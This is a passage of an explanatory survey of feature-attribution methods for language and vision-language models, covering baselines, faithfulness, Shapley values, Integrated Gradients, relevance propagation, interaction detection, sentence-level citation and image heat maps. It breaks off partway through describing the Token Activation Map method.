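# Tracing the decisions of language and vision-language models to input features and internal features

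## What does it mean to explain a model's decision by its features?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among features. Researchers apply it to language models, which continue a text piece by piece, and to vision-language models, which also take images and answer questions about them. An *input feature* is a part of what the model receives, such as a word, a sentence or a region of a photograph. An *internal feature* is a quantity the model computes while producing its output, such as the activation of a single neuron. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to a chosen output.

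An engineer whose model has put an invented fact into a summary may want to know whether a passage in the source document led to it. A safety researcher may want to find the part of a prompt that caused a harmful reply. A model that correctly answers a question about a chart may have used the chart, or it may have relied only on the wording of the question. The number assigned to a feature helps in these cases only if it reflects what happened inside the network.

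### From words to output scores

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned in training. Almost all modern language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way of looking at this stack that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The vector is a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

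A layer adds to the stream through attention and through an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, uses them to average transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

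After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A long answer therefore comes from many separate predictions, each based on the prompt and everything the model has generated so far.

Software can also run the calculation backwards to get a *gradient*, which is the rate at which a chosen output score would change if a number in the input or inside the network changed slightly. One backward pass computes this rate for every such number, and many attribution methods start from these rates.

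### How images get in

One kind of vision-language model matches pictures with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. The score for a picture and a caption is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is high when the two point in similar directions. A training batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the N true ones and lowers that of the rest. CLIP doesn't generate text, so the output to explain is a similarity score or the difference between the scores of two captions.

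The other main kind of vision-language model writes text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one such model, LLaVA, by joining CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The encoder divides the image into patches and returns a vector for each. A learned projection matrix converts these vectors to the length of word embeddings, and the resulting *visual tokens* join the words of the question in the sequence. The language model then processes them like any other token and writes its answer as usual. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), the InternVL and Qwen-VL series later adopted this pipeline. It still works at much larger scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) enabled GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, to take images as input by training only a 50-million-parameter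 projector between it and an existing image encoder.

Gemma 3's encoder, for example, takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels, splits it into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches to leave 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token corresponds only loosely to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, because encoders of this type have their own attention layers. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that a patch's vector therefore carries global structure as well as local detail. Credit assigned to a visual token thus does not necessarily belong to the corresponding square of the image.

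A few newer models have no visual encoder and project raw image patches directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* and found that, without an encoder, the early layers of the language model took over its function.

### When contributions add up

Suppose a program scores film reviews by adding a fixed weight for each word, with +2.0 for "gorgeous", 0 for "but" and −0.5 for "slow". The review "gorgeous but slow" scores 1.5, and the weights fully explain why. Deleting "gorgeous" lowers the score by 2.0, and deleting "slow" raises it by 0.5. The gradient for each word is its weight, and the three contributions sum to the score.

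Even this explanation depends on two choices. The *target* is the quantity being explained, here the total score. The *baseline* is the reference point against which each word is measured, here an empty review. In general, the contribution of word i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and x′ᵢ is its value in the baseline. If the baseline is instead an average review, in which "gorgeous" has a value of 0.1 and "slow" a value of 0.2, the contributions become +1.8 and −0.4. The contributions are exact for either baseline, but they now sum to 1.4, which is how much higher this review scores than the average one.

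A model that has learned how "never" changes the word after it might score "dull" at −2, "never" at 0 and "never dull" at +1. Deleting "never" lowers the score by 3 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 1, so the two words get 4 points of credit for a score of 1. Adding the words one at a time gives credits that sum to the score, but the split depends on the order. If "dull" is added first, it gets −2 and "never" gets +3. If "never" is added first, it gets 0 and "dull" gets +1. The score comes from the combination, so dividing it between the two words requires choosing a rule.

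A transformer is full of such combinations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does show that each logit is the sum of contributions from all attention heads, all MLP layers and the last token's embedding, if the scaling factor in the final normalisation step is treated as a constant. But each component's contribution depends on the words through successive layers of attention weights and nonlinear functions, so the logit is not a sum of separate contributions from each word.

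The gradient does not solve this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that it measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while people usually care about the effect of removing a word altogether. The two agree only where the network is close to linear, which ordinary training does not encourage. The paper introduces Steerling-8B, a model in which part of the sum holds by design. Each logit is an exact total of contributions from concepts with human-readable labels, plus an explicit remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. However, the exact sum covers only the step from concepts to logits, and a deep network still computes the concepts from the words.

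### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

When a model's output is not a simple sum of feature contributions, an attribution can look right and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were mixing up two properties of explanations. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge.

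An explanation can also help its users without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

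*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which two methods attribute the same decision to different words. A model rated "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. Attention weights picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while a gradient method picked out "a" and "movie" and did worse than randomly chosen words in every trial. The gradient method's explanation was both implausible and unfaithful here, but Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across the three models they checked.

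In ordinary speech, calling something the reason for a decision implies that the decision might have gone differently without it. Most researchers in the field read attributions the same way, as causal claims, so they can test whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on the model. Finding information inside the network is not enough, because a vector may contain a fact that no later layer uses. *Ablation* means removing a feature, or replacing its value with zero or an average, and observing how the output changes. A related intervention replaces the value with one from a run on a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing one MLP output this way changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

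In a coarse ablation, Lee and colleagues withheld the images from their vision-enabled version of GLM-5.2. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, fell from 56.8% to 42.3%, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. The model evidently did not need the images for much of its score. On the related MMMU benchmark, the effect varied by subject. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 36.7% in accounting but rose from 56.7% to 63.3% in art.

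Interventions have their own weaknesses. A zeroed activation or a sentence with words removed may be unlike anything that occurred in training, so the model's output may change more because the input is unusual than because the missing feature matters. Later components also sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which hides its role. To address the first problem, Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. This definition is more precise than "reflects the reasoning process" but arguably weaker, because two different mechanisms could respond identically to every intervention in the family.

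Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to remain unachievable. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of rejecting it at the first counterexample.

### Fixing the question first

An attribution can also mislead by explaining something other than what the reader wants to understand, usually because of the chosen target. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, distinguish why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" from why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking". The word "dog" could well explain the first choice but contribute little to the second, since dogs also walk. An attribution for "barking" alone mixes these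 reasons with everything that makes an English verb likely in that position, and usually gives the most credit to the word just before it. A contrastive attribution instead explains the difference between two tokens' logits. This is also a mathematically suitable target, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

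Generated text raises a further difficulty because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir", it predicts "noir" from an input that includes "Le chien est". Those words help a great deal in predicting that an adjective comes next, but the model wrote them itself. Whether they may receive credit depends on what one wants to know. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) therefore proposes that every attribution come with a "contract" stating the score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the generation process, and the features eligible for credit. Three contracts fit the French example.

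| Question | Output | Eligible for credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in the available context helped to predict "noir"? | "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Which words of the prompt account for "noir", given the French so far? | "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt shaped the translation? | The whole sentence | Prompt | The whole sentence |

The credit concentrates on "Le chien est" under the first contract and moves to "black" under the second. Holding text fixed means the model still receives it unchanged, but the method leaves it out of the comparison with the baseline.

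Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with OLMoE, a small open model. The study used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. When all text was eligible for credit, the model's own earlier words received 29% and the user's question received 25%. Formatting tokens received another 36%, much of it on the token that marks the start of the text. Someone who took these numbers to show the prompt's influence would conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. In the case of the invented fact in a summary, this mistake would lead the engineer to change how the model generates text when the problem might be in a passage of the source document.

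Restricting credit to the prompt changed the ranking of prompt tokens as well as the scale of their scores. The rank correlation between the results with and without the restriction was 0.63. Switching the score between a token's logit, log-probability and probability also reordered the words, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, although all three describe the same prediction.

Some of that reshuffling may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, and the routing can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients attributions should sum to the total change in the score. With 200 steps along the path, their sum was off by a median of 47%, and by 17% when Nguyen held the routing fixed. On a purely linear model, like the three-word review, the same code recovered the exact contributions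 to within a relative error of 0.00001. The OLMoE rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of attribution did more damage than deleting them in random order for 91% of the predictions.

A fair test of an explanation depends on what the explanation claims. If the claim is about how the prompt influenced a particular answer, the tester should change the prompt and have the model re-score that same answer. Letting the model write a new answer and comparing the two would test a different claim.

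## How is a language model's output traced to the words of its input?

Researchers trace a language model's output to the words of its prompt in two main ways. Some methods change the prompt, run the model again and compare the scores, which works even on a model available only through a company's interface. Other methods work backwards through the model's calculation from the output to the words. These require access to the model's internals, but several need only one extra pass through the model. Both kinds of method have to handle words that act in combination, like "never" and "dull", and much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they do this.

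### Removing words and running the model again

The most direct method, *leave-one-out*, deletes one feature at a time. Let N be the full set of n input features, and let f(S) be the target when only the features in S are present. Feature i then gets

f(N) − f(N without i),

and the whole prompt takes n + 1 runs. The target is usually the log-probability of the answer that the model originally gave, so the model re-scores the same text each time.

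Two recent variants avoid the unusual inputs that deletion creates. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) average the answer's probability over every token that could stand in the word's position, weighting each token by its probability given the rest of the prompt. The word's attribution is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the real word to this average. The exact average covers the entire vocabulary, so it takes far more computation than a deletion. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) instead add random noise to a word's embedding. For each token, they find the largest amount of noise they can add before the predicted word changes. They then apply the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and record how far the prediction's probability falls.

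Leave-one-out credits also need not sum to the score, as "never dull" showed. *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, fix this by averaging over every order in which the words could arrive. For "never dull", the average over the two orders is −0.5 for "dull" and +1.5 for "never", which sum to the score of 1. In general,

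φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists the guarantees that make this rule attractive. The attributions sum to f(N) minus the score of an empty prompt. Features that make the same difference to every set get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. This is the only rule with these properties that also adds the attributions when two scores are added.

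Computing Shapley values exactly takes one run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. Twenty sentences need more than a million runs, so the widely used SHAP methods estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Language models also usually pick tokens at random, so the same subset can produce different outputs. The Shapley sums add a subset's score in some places and subtract it in others. If the model writes a new output each time, these terms no longer cancel and the total is wrong. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee of a correct total by storing the first output for each subset and reusing it. Another way to avoid the problem is to re-score a fixed answer for each subset instead of generating a new one.

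*LIME*, which dates from 2016, replaces the exact average with a fitted line. It deletes random groups of features, records the score each time, and looks for the linear formula that best predicts those scores. If zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME chooses weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ ]² + a penalty on large or numerous weights,

where π(z) gives more importance to versions that are close to the original prompt. The weights are the attributions. The user decides how many runs to pay for, and can check on fresh deletions how well the formula predicts the model's behaviour. If it predicts badly, the weights mean little.

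### Following the calculation backwards

*Gradient × input* multiplies each input value xᵢ by the gradient of the target score f with respect to that value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. A token's embedding contains many values, so the token's attribution is the sum of these products. The method takes one forward pass and one backward pass for the entire prompt. For a linear score, it gives the exact contributions relative to a baseline of zero. For a nonlinear score, it assumes that the slope at the actual prompt stays constant down to zero. When the score has levelled off, for instance because several words would each have been enough, the slope is close to zero and those words receive almost no attribution.

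*Integrated Gradients* collects the slope along the way. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient over the path:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. At each small step, the change in f is the sum of the changes due to each input, so over the whole path the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called *completeness*. It holds for the integral, but software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which requires a backward pass. The resulting sum can be far from f(x) − f(x′), as it was in Nguyen's study of OLMoE. The points along the path also don't correspond to real words, and researchers have to choose the baseline. Some use embeddings of zeros, and others use the end-of-text token.

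*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) gets its totals right in another way. Its inventors designed it to find the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation to transformers, explains. The method starts with the output score, calls it *relevance*, and hands it back layer by layer. If a neuron with relevance 2 received 3 units of input from one source and 1 unit from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The common form of this rule is

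Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. The small constant ε stops the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Apart from the little that ε absorbs, every layer's relevance sums to the output score. This is the *conservation rule*.

Relevance can pass straight through a nonlinear function of a single number, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies attention weights by vectors from other positions, both of which depend on the prompt, and the softmax makes each weight depend on all the others. Early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers had rules for attention blocks but left out the MLPs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*,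 supplied rules for the whole network. The method takes about as much compute as a single backward pass, because LRP can run as gradient × input with altered gradients at certain layers, a form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes out. In tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the existing alternatives.

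In transformers, however, conservation is only approximate. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax and describes it as stable but non-conservative. *Revisiting LRP* points out that relevance is also lost because earlier versions of LRP ignored the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. Even perfect conservation would not show that an attribution is correct, because a rule that gave all the relevance to the first word would also conserve it.

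Attention weights take the least extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them. Researchers take the weights from the position that predicts the next token and average them over heads, and sometimes over layers. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to track how information mixes from one layer to the next. A weight shows how much of a token's vector goes into the mixture, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with the result. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

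Two recent comparisons ranked attribution methods differently on the same set of factual prompts, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B by blanking out the top-ranked tokens, or everything except those tokens. On their combined score, last-layer attention reached 19.6, Integrated Gradients 14.6 and gradient × input 8.7, barely above the 8.6 of a random ranking. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B by masking parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its attribution. In their test, last-layer attention did no better than chance, and gradient × input beat Integrated Gradients by 0.59 to 0.38 on a scale where chance is 0. The models are closely related, so most of the reversal probably comes from the difference between the tests. Each paper also introduced a new method, which came first in that paper's comparison.

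### When two words matter together

A model with only two inputs shows where the methods differ. Suppose an answer appears only if two passages are both in the prompt. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for present and 0 for absent, the score is x₁ AND x₂, which equals x₁x₂. If either passage would be enough because both state the same fact, the score is x₁ OR x₂, which equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. In both cases, the prompt contains both passages and has a score of 1, and the baseline is an empty prompt with a score of 0.

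Under AND, deleting either passage removes the answer, so leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 1. Gradient × input also gives 1, because the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1. Integrated Gradients gives ½, because both inputs equal α along its path and the gradient, also α, averages ½ from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is also ½, the average of the 0 a passage contributes when added first and the 1 it contributes when added second. Under OR, deleting one passage changes nothing and the gradient, 1 − x₂, is 0, so leave-one-out and gradient × input both give 0. Integrated Gradients still gives ½, the average of 1 − α along the path. The Shapley value is also still ½, because a passage now contributes 1 when added first and 0 when added second.

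| Method | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction of the pair | +1 | −1 |

Leave-one-out and gradient × input agree here because each function is linear in each input when the other is held fixed, which is rarely true of a network. Their totals are wrong in both columns. Under OR, they also make two passages look irrelevant when either one is enough to produce the answer, so an engineer might delete both and lose the answer. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values get the total right but give the same result for two opposite situations.

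The *interaction*, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), measures how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means the inputs complement each other, and a negative one means they are redundant.

Measuring interactions one by one soon becomes impossible. Among 100 words there are about 75 million groups of five, and earlier methods that went through every group could handle only around 20 features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter and that those groups are small. Their method (the name is short for Spectral Explainer) rewrites the model's score as

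f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T of features and |S∩T| counts the members of T that remain in the prompt. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. For both AND and OR, each single-feature coefficient F is −¼. Only the pair's coefficient reveals the type of combination, with +¼ for AND and −¼ for OR.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. It deletes words in patterns chosen so that the resulting scores give sums of many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the runs with certain words switched between present and absent. Each switch either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group, so the sequence of flips identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting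 code, like those used to recover messages from noisy lines, so the small coefficients in the same sum have little effect. After identifying a group, SPEX subtracts the group's effect and continues.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately at predicting the models' scores after random deletions. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This match is limited evidence of an interaction because, as *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out, the annotators supplied a flat list, which cannot confirm how the sentences combine.

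An experiment with the trolley problem is more convincing. The prompt described a trolley heading away from five people, so nobody needed to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The model had apparently responded to the wording of the famous puzzle. The experiment covers only one prompt and one model, but SPEX's explanation correctly predicted the effect of a change that SHAP's got wrong.

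SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs for 100 features, which is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that when an interaction among features is important, the smaller interactions within it usually are too, such as the pairs within a group of three words. In samples from a review task and an image-captioning task, removing one member from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees capture this nesting easily because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore deletes random sets of features, trains a sequence of small trees to predict the model's scores, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

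ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but was only about three times faster for a small text classifier and five times faster for CLIP. It predicted the models' scores about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit, and removing the features it picked out changed the output over 20% more. Butler and colleagues also found that the trees do poorly when a few large interactions matter but their parts do not. A list of interactions is also harder to read than a list of words, and neither paper does much to address this.

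### Crediting sentences and passages

When a prompt contains whole documents, scores for every word are slow to compute and hard to use. An engineer looking for the source of an invented fact wants to find the sentence that led to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* citations, which point to text that supports a statement, from *contributive* citations, which point to text that caused the model to write it. The engineer needs a contributive citation, because a sentence that the model misread can cause a false statement in a summary without supporting it.

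ContextCite works much like LIME. It removes a random selection of sentences from the context, uses the model to re-score the original statement, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which sentences were present. The score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the statement's probability, because a linear formula can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1. ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the task, since a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs small. For a question about Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences, ContextCite needed 32 runs, about a third of what leave-one-out takes.

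Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Giving the top-ranked sentences back to the model also helped it judge whether its own answers were correct.

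Deleting many random sentences at once has an advantage over leave-one-out when documents repeat information. A linear fit to all four versions of the OR example gives each passage a score of ½, whereas leave-one-out gives each 0. The fit also gives each passage ½ in the AND case, so ContextCite can identify the passages but can't show whether the model needed both.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework called MExGen. To limit the number of model runs, MExGen first scores sentences or paragraphs, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. It can compute the scores with leave-one-out, a version of Shapley values restricted to neighbouring units, or a modified LIME. Ordinary LIME runs the model thousands of times by default. The modified version runs it about five to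 ten times per unit and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original.

MExGen also works with models that return text without probabilities. Such a model writes a new answer for each altered prompt, and a separate measure compares it with the original answer. BERTScore, which compares the two texts using another model's embeddings, gave the results closest to those obtained with probabilities. The comparison also picks up differences in wording unrelated to the missing sentence.

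Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged the methods by removing the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. For Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the three MExGen versions scored between 54.9 and 57.0, against 38.5 for a SHAP variant with at least as many runs. MExGen came out ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and plain leave-one-out never scored much lower than the more elaborate alternatives. MExGen's rankings were also more faithful than the models' own, although DeepSeek-V3's were nearly as faithful on news articles.

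In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore reflected the model better, while 35% favoured those based on the model's probabilities. The automated tests had suggested that the probability-based explanations were better. But the study measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

### When the answer builds on itself

None of these methods alone can fully trace a long answer, because later steps can depend on the input through earlier ones. Suppose a prompt says that Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and then gives 2 pens away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". If ContextCite removes the sentence about the boxes while holding the first calculation fixed, the model can still take the 12 from its own text. The sentence then gets little credit for the final answer, even though the 12 came from it.

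The usual shortcut for longer passages computes attributions for each output token, discards the credit given to earlier output, and adds up the rest. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution. Their method, CAGE, instead passes the credit given to earlier output back to the prompt. It can use any attribution method for single predictions. CAGE first computes how much each generated token or sentence drew on each earlier part of the prompt and output. It then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the credits for each generated token or sentence sum to 1.

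Suppose 0.9 of the credit for the first calculation goes to the sentence about boxes and 0.1 to the sentence about giving pens away. For the final answer, 0.1 of the credit goes to the boxes sentence, 0.3 to the giving-away sentence and 0.6 to the first calculation. CAGE divides that 0.6 between the two sentences in the same proportions as the credit for the first calculation. The boxes sentence ends up with 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the giving-away sentence with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Row attribution would have kept only the 0.1 and the 0.3, ranking the giving-away sentence higher.

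For text of any length, CAGE collects the credits in a matrix A, with a row for each piece of text and a column for each piece it could draw on. The total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influence, A² the influence that passes through one intermediate piece, and so on. The series comes to an end because text can influence only what follows it. The result is a graph of pieces of text, with no internal features in it.

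Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and ran it on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets: lists of facts, some of which the model must repeat; arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences; and MorehopQA, which requires several steps of reasoning over longer texts. In the main tests, they removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better.

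The paper's headline gains, 40% on average and 134% at most, come from a different measure, used only on the word problems. It counts the necessary sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. The measure assumes that a model should rely on all the necessary sentences about equally, so it partly tests whether the explanation looks like a sensible solution to the problem.

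CAGE sets negative values to zero, which hides any text that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values can otherwise multiply along the chain and overwhelm the result. In their check on MorehopQA, dropping the rescaling clearly hurt when the credits came from deletions, but helped slightly when they came from attention combined with Integrated Gradients. They did not compare CAGE with fitted formulas like ContextCite's. CAGE also traces every answer entirely to the prompt, because the credits for each piece always sum to 1. ContextCite, by contrast, can leave a statement without a source, which may indicate that the model drew on what it learned in training.

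## How is a vision-language model's answer traced to the image and the question?

In a model like LLaVA, visual tokens and words pass through the same layers, so the methods that trace an answer to words can also assign credit to parts of an image. Researchers usually draw the result as a heat map over the image. An image isn't already divided into units the way text is divided into words, so the result depends on which regions researchers choose. A heat map also has a brightest spot even when the model took its answer entirely from the question, so researchers need a separate test of how much the image mattered.

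### From gradients to heat maps

Selvaraju and colleagues devised Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional image classifiers. These networks turn a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids. Each cell records how strongly a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, appears in that part of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the target score over each feature map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

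heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all cells.

Here y is the target score and Aᵏ is the k-th feature map. Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the target. The grid may have as few as 7 × 7 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph, so the smooth map has less detail than it seems to.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a relevance method for transformers that combine images and text. It starts with a table R in which each token is relevant only to itself. At every layer, it multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. This gives a matrix Ā, and the table becomes

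R ← R + ĀR.

After the last layer, the row for the answer's position contains a relevance score for every visual token and every word. The gradient discounts attention that doesn't affect the target, which attention rollout can't do. However, the update has no step for the MLPs.

Masking needs no access to the network's internals. *Occlusion*, which is leave-one-out for images, covers one square at a time with grey and measures how far the answer's probability falls. An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 runs, including one with the whole picture. RISE hides many random parts at once and takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map. Occlusion can miss evidence that appears more than once, as leave-one-out does with repeated passages. If a photograph shows two buses and the question is whether there is a bus, covering either one changes nothing.

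### A map for every word

When a model writes a caption, each token has its own heat map, and the words already written can distort that map. For example, "fork" is likely after "a plate with a knife and", whatever the picture shows.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that the maps of related words run together. In one example, the map for "fork" also lit up the plate, which the caption had mentioned earlier. Their method, TAM, removes this overlap in three steps. It first takes the final vector at each visual token's position and computes the logit that this position would give to the word being explained. With F as the matrix of these vectors and wᵢ as the output weights for word i, the raw map is

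Aᵢ = max(0, Fwᵢ).

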